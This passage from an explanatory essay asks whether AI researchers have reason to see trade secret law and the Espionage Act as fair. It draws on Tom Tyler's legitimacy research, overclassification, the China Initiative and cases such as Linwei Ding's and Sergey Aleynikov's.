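| Regulator or watchdog | Immune from trade secret claims if she reports a suspected violation in confidence; California also forbids retaliation for reporting some catastrophic dangers | Lawful if she goes to the agency's inspector general; the law forbids reprisals, but she normally cannot sue |
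| Lawyer | Immune on the same terms | Lawful only if the lawyer has a clearance and permission to hear the details |
| Congress | Probably immune on the same terms | Lawful if she goes to the intelligence committees through the official procedure |
| Press | No immunity; the lab can fire and sue her, but a criminal charge is unlikely unless she meant to benefit someone economically | A crime, with up to 10 years in prison per count |
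| Public | The same as for the press | The same as for the press |

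## Do researchers have reason to regard these laws as fair?

Researchers have more reason to think trade secret law is fair than to think the Espionage Act is. A company that accuses an engineer has to prove in court that the information was a trade secret, and the engineer remains free to change jobs. But few engineers can afford to wait for that proof, and those of Chinese descent have reason to wonder whether prosecutors treat them like everyone else. The government labels its secrets more clearly than companies do, but it labels far too much information as secret, and senior officials who leak it often receive light punishments.

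Whether researchers regard these laws as fair matters because prosecutors charge so few trade secret thieves and leakers. A researcher who could safely repeat a secret over dinner may still keep it because the rule seems fair.

### Why people obey when nobody is watching

Tom Tyler, a social psychologist at Yale Law School, has studied this question since the 1980s. For his main study, he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and how likely they thought punishment was. He also asked whether they felt they ought to obey the law and the police even when they disagreed, a feeling he calls legitimacy. Tyler writes in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* that both legitimacy and people's own moral values predicted obedience better than the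 risk of punishment did.

Tyler and his colleagues later asked New Yorkers, corporate bankers and law enforcement agents similar questions. The table shows how strongly legitimacy and expected consequences each predicted what people said they did, where zero means no link.

| Group | Behavior | Legitimacy | Expected consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,653 New Yorkers | Obeying the law | 0.13 | 0.08 |
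| 1,653 New Yorkers | Helping the police | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 540 bankers | Following company rules | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 540 bankers | Following them voluntarily | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 209 law enforcement agents | Following their organization's rules | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 209 law enforcement agents | Following them voluntarily | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The bankers are the closest of these groups to AI engineers, though they had been with their firm for 13 years on average, much longer than most people stay at an AI lab. Tyler and Steven Blader, who describe the study in an article for NYU Stern, asked the bankers how often they followed policies even when no one would know, how closely their supervisors watched them, and how much getting caught breaking a policy would hurt them.

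People may rate themselves too favorably on a questionnaire, so Blader and Tyler ran a second study of employees in many American industries and asked some of their supervisors to rate them. This time, employees followed the rules more if they expected their supervisors to notice what they did. In one analysis, rewards and punishments had more influence on ordinary compliance than values did, which the researchers had not predicted. Values still mattered more for whether employees followed rules when no one was watching, which is the behavior a lab needs from someone who remembers its secrets.

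These effects are real but modest. Legitimacy, perceived risk and opinions of police performance together explained only 3% of the differences in how well New Yorkers obeyed the law. Among the bankers, legitimacy and expected consequences explained 8% of the differences in ordinary compliance. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a conscientious person may both follow rules and think well of whoever makes them. A study of Australians arrested for drunk driving has the same problem, although it used police records instead of people's own accounts. Over the next two years, the police rearrested 3.3% of those who thought the law highly legitimate and 15.6% of those who did not.

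Tyler believes that authorities can earn legitimacy by acting fairly. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), he says this means letting people state their case, deciding neutrally and consistently, explaining the decision, and treating people with respect and concern. The criminologist Daniel Nagin is less sure that fair treatment makes people more law-abiding. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, he and Telep reviewed the newer studies and still found no good evidence that fairer treatment causes more compliance.

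Even if Tyler is only partly right, fairness could matter a good deal to AI labs, because the legal threat is weak. He cites an estimate that the risk of punishment has little or no effect on behavior until it reaches about 30%. A researcher who repeats an idea in conversation faces a far lower risk than that.

Labs also depend on people reporting what they see. In the table, legitimacy predicts helping the police more strongly than it predicts obeying the law. Google learned about Linwei Ding's start-up from a tip. Someone who thinks that prosecutors hound Chinese engineers, or that companies sue people for leaving, might not have sent it.

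Ding's case also shows how a workplace rule can fail when employees don't respect it. His intern testified that after Google told staff to return to the office in 2023, it was not uncommon for them to swipe badges for one another, according to The Wire China. She swiped Ding's badge for him, which helped him hide that he was in China.

A lab that responds to such behavior with more surveillance may make the problem worse. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, warns that heavy monitoring makes employees feel distrusted and weakens their commitment to the company. But a lab cannot protect its model weights by trust alone. Tyler's later review is more hopeful about combining monitoring with trust. In a study of policing in high-crime areas, officers trained to treat people fairly both reduced crime and gained legitimacy. A lab could similarly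 tell its staff what it logs and why, and let them explain a suspicious download before punishing them.

Four tests follow fairly naturally from Tyler's research and what researchers have at stake: whether the law defines the secret narrowly, whether an independent judge checks it, whether the law treats like cases alike, and whether people keep their careers. The last concerns outcomes more than procedure. Tyler finds that people care less about outcomes than about procedure, but he mostly studied encounters with the police and courts in which people had much less to lose than a career.

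### Is the secret narrowly defined?

Neither system gives researchers clear notice of what they must keep secret. A lab does not have to list its trade secrets in advance, and its confidentiality agreement usually covers much more than the law would protect. An engineer who asks whether a particular training technique is secret may only be told to assume that it is.

The definition usually narrows once a case reaches court. Waymo began with 121 alleged secrets and went to trial with eight. A company that sues under California's trade secret statute must identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand evidence about them from the other side. This stops the company from searching a rival's files first and deciding afterward what was stolen. But a federal appeals court held in 2025 that the Defend Trade Secrets Act has no such requirement, so a company can avoid the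 rule by suing only under federal law.

The markings on classified documents give people who handle them much better notice, but officials mark too many documents. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the government's security rules encouraged overclassification and kept agencies from sharing what they knew. In 2006, the office that oversees classification audited a sample of 1,353 records that agencies had pulled from the open shelves of the National Archives. It found that 24% clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12% were questionable. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators in 2022 that flaws in the classification system were harming national security and democratic goals.

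The rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, later wrote that embarrassment was often the real concern. He admitted in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from publishing those papers.

Overclassification damages legitimacy because people learn from experience what a label means. An engineer who sees "secret" on both a cafeteria schedule and a list of foreign agents could reasonably stop taking the label seriously, even though disclosing the list might get people killed.

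### Does an independent judge check it?

Trade secret law has the clear advantage here. The owner has to prove that the secret exists, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant did something wrong. A judge with no stake in the company decides whether the owner has proved this. Judge Lin twice dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI because xAI had not met its burden.

This protects only a defendant who can afford to keep litigating. A trade secret case that reaches trial can easily cost each side hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a large one costs millions. A lab can treat that as an ordinary business expense, but an engineer whose new employer will not pay the lawyers may have to settle even a weak claim, give up the new job, or both.

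A company can therefore frighten its other employees with a lawsuit it would probably lose. OpenAI accuses Apple of using its power over departing staff in roughly this way, which Apple denies. It is hard to say how common the practice is, because when a threat works, the engineer stays and there is no court case to count.

A private dispute can also become a criminal case. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied parts of its high-frequency trading code in 2009 before leaving for a start-up that had offered to roughly triple his pay. The FBI arrested him within days of the bank's complaint. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to more than eight years in prison. He had served about a year when a federal appeals court overturned the conviction because the Economic Espionage Act at the time did not cover software a company used only internally.

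The Manhattan district attorney then charged him under state law over the same code. A second jury convicted him on one count. The trial judge threw out the conviction, but higher courts restored it. He got no further prison time, but the affair lasted nine years. Congress had meanwhile closed the gap in the federal law.

Aleynikov did take the code, and Goldman had good reason to object. His case is still troubling because he went to prison under a statute that did not apply to him, over a breach of confidentiality rules that the bank could have pursued in a civil suit. He had already served a year when the courts corrected the mistake.

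The Espionage Act offers less of a check. The official who classifies a document works for the same government that prosecutes people who leak it. Prosecutors under section 793 must persuade a jury that the document relates to the national defense, but judges usually defer to the government's view of the danger. Under section 798, which protects codes and intercepted communications, a defendant generally cannot avoid conviction by arguing that officials should never have classified the material.

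The classification system has some internal remedies. The 2009 executive order tells cleared employees to challenge a classification they believe is improper and forbids retaliation against them for doing so. A panel of officials from several agencies hears appeals, and it has released at least part of most of the documents that people have asked it to declassify. This suggests that the panel is willing to overrule agencies, and that the agencies were wrong fairly often, at least about the documents someone cared enough to appeal.

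### Are like cases treated alike?

The strongest complaint about trade secret prosecutions concerns scientists of Chinese descent. In November 2018, the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program to find and prosecute people who stole technology for China. Under the program, prosecutors soon accused many professors of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms, not of stealing anything.

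*MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the initiative's cases in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Many of the others were awaiting trial or were in China, so the low conviction rate does not mean that the rest were innocent.

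Prosecutors did particularly badly in cases against professors. They dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after concluding that they could not prove them. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to agree. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, of the University of Kansas, but judges later overturned all his convictions, the last in 2024. The program also had successes, including the case against Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Another was the case against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, whom a jury convicted of lying about his Chinese funding.

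Andrew Chongseh Kim, who studied Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2020, also found that convicted defendants with Asian names received sentences about twice as long as those with Western names. He estimated that as many as one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been innocent. Both findings need some caution, because thefts for a foreign government may deserve longer sentences, and because Kim inferred innocence from cases that ended without a serious conviction, which can also happen when the defendant is guilty.

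The effect on scientists' trust is easier to see. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers;
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States;
- 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them;
- 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

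Scientists who felt threatened were probably more likely to respond, so the true shares may be lower. In a separate 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, about half of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists.

These were university scientists, but AI labs hire from much the same group. According to the research group MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

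The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who reviewed it for the department, said he found no sign that bias drove any decision. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. In 2024, the House of Representatives voted to bring the program back under another name, but the bill never became law.

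### The dispute over China in Ding's case

Prosecutors charged Ding two years after the initiative ended, and the question came up again. In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that the choice of country had something to do with the espionage charges. The remark was not a ruling, but a presiding judge rarely expresses this suspicion, which many Chinese American scientists share.

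A defendant can ask a court to dismiss charges as selective prosecution, but almost nobody succeeds. Since *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who claims racial bias has to show that prosecutors intended to discriminate and that they did not charge similar people of another race. Anthony Levandowski is a weak comparison. He took far more files than Ding and never faced an espionage count, but he took them to an American company, and section 1831 applies only when a foreign government stands to benefit. A better comparison would be an engineer who copied files for a start-up in France or Israel and then approached state-owned customers there. If prosecutors charged that engineer only with theft, Chhabria's feeling would be better supported.

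The authorities also handled the two men very differently. Levandowski turned himself in. Two months before prosecutors charged Ding, at least 18 officers arrived early one morning to search his home and handcuffed him at gunpoint while he was half dressed. Agents later told him that he was not under arrest, according to The Wire China. The FBI had some reason to hurry, because Ding was about to fly to Beijing. But Tyler argues that people judge the law partly by whether its officers treat them with respect, and other Chinese engineers will have read about the search.

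After the verdict, Ding's lawyers claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Each side in an American trial can remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their race. If the other side points to signs of discrimination, the lawyer who removed the juror must give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026 and denied a new trial on that ground, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. His decision carries some weight because he had been openly skeptical of the prosecutors, and two months later he acquitted Ding of espionage.

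Prosecutors deny that nationality played a role in the case, and they told the jury that wanting China to succeed was not a crime. The evidence of theft supports their denial, since Google would presumably have reported any engineer who copied 1,255 documents and faked his presence at the office.

The department's general defense is that it follows the evidence. During the China Initiative, it said that about 80% of its economic espionage cases involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. If China steals more than other countries and recruits mainly people with family or professional ties there, even fair prosecutors would charge a disproportionate number of people of Chinese descent. This is a good answer to the raw percentages, but it does not explain why prosecutors charged professors on evidence that turned out to be unsound, or why they added an espionage charge against Ding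 when all their evidence about the Chinese state dated from after the copying.

### Senior and junior leakers

In cases involving classified information, the unequal treatment mostly follows rank. David Petraeus, who shared secrets with his biographer, got probation. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, got 13 months in prison for discussing one report about North Korea with a Fox News reporter. After Petraeus made his deal in 2015, Kim's lawyer wrote to the Justice Department to complain of a "profound double standard". James Cartwright, a retired general who had been the second-highest officer in the American military, admitted lying to investigators about his conversations with reporters. President Obama pardoned him in January 2017, before he was sentenced.

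The more lenient treatment of senior officials has partial explanations. They often have authority to discuss secrets with outsiders, which makes it harder to prove that they knew a disclosure was unlawful. They can also threaten to reveal more secrets in their defense. Petraeus's biographer had a clearance and published none of the material, unlike the Fox News reporter. John Bolton's conviction also shows that high rank does not always prevent a felony charge.

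None of this would satisfy a junior analyst who has seen few senior officials go to prison. Influence can also protect people from punishment under trade secret law, as Levandowski's pardon shows.

### Do people keep their careers?

In California, an engineer who leaves an AI lab without taking anything can do the same kind of work at a rival. This is probably the best reason for researchers to accept trade secret law, since they can still use their skills even though they give up the right to reveal particular information. Even Levandowski stayed in the industry, running Pronto, which makes self-driving technology for trucks.

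But an accusation can do lasting damage long before a verdict. The emergency order against Xuechen Li kept him out of generative AI work before any trial. In 2015, armed agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly sending China the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater, and he lost his post as interim department head. Prosecutors dropped the case four months after his arrest, when other physicists explained that his emails described a different device. Anming Hu spent more than a year under house arrest. His university fired him before his acquittal and rehired him afterward.

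People who work with classified information risk more, because the government can end a career in intelligence by withdrawing a clearance, without a trial. Thomas Drake, the NSA official whose felony charges collapsed, ended up working in an Apple store. Petraeus kept his job at KKR, a large investment firm. An AI engineer who lost a clearance would be better off than Drake because plenty of well-paid AI work doesn't require one, though that could change if the government classified most of that work.

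### What researchers agreed to

Defenders of both systems say that nobody forces researchers to accept these duties. AI engineers sign confidentiality agreements in return for high pay and access to a lab's computers and ideas, and most have other offers and could refuse. Each engineer also benefits when colleagues sign, because a lab that could not keep secrets would share much less with its own staff.

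Researchers' consent justifies the promise to keep secrets better than it justifies the other terms a lab might attach. Few people negotiate those terms, and they get little in return for a term that arrives after they have already earned their shares, as OpenAI's ban on criticism did. Congress decided that a breach should be a crime, and researchers don't agree to that merely by agreeing to keep a secret.

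People with security clearances have accepted their duty more deliberately. They go through a background investigation and a briefing, and they sign an agreement that lists the criminal laws they could break. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval. He had to hand over everything he earned from the book, even though the government did not claim that it revealed any secrets.

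The government also has more to protect. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, exposed a network of agents, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of them. No trade secret case has caused anything comparable. A researcher could reasonably accept a harsher law for such information, even one that ignores good motives. The argument is much weaker for the large share of classified documents whose disclosure could not do such harm, and prosecutors can use the same statute for both kinds.

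### What AI researchers have said

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they consider trade secret law or the Espionage Act fair, or whether their view of these laws affects what they tell friends at other labs. The closest evidence is about secrecy and trust more generally.

In 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents had high trust in scientific organizations to manage AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries. If that is still true, many of them would accept a lab's secrecy rules more readily than the Pentagon's. A strong majority also thought institutions should review research for possible harms before it is published, so they did not believe every result should be public.

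In 2018, more than 3,000 researchers also signed an open letter pledging not to write for or review papers for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers, because they wanted research in their field to be free to read. That shows how strong the norm of openness was, though many AI researchers have since taken jobs at companies that publish much less. The same year, thousands of Google employees signed an open letter objecting to the company's analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon. Their complaint was more about war than secrecy, but people who refuse to do military work are unlikely to welcome having their own work classified.

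The Right to Warn letter of 2024 is the most direct statement from people inside the leading labs. Its 13 signatories wanted to speak freely about risks but accepted trade secrets as a limit. They felt strongly enough to speak out, so their colleagues may be more content with the rules or care less about them.

There is even less evidence about AI researchers of Chinese descent. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave. He is only one person, and he was objecting to his employer rather than to a law. A survey like Xie's, conducted at the leading labs, would show whether he is unusual and whether engineers who feel under suspicion are less willing to report a colleague who is copying files.
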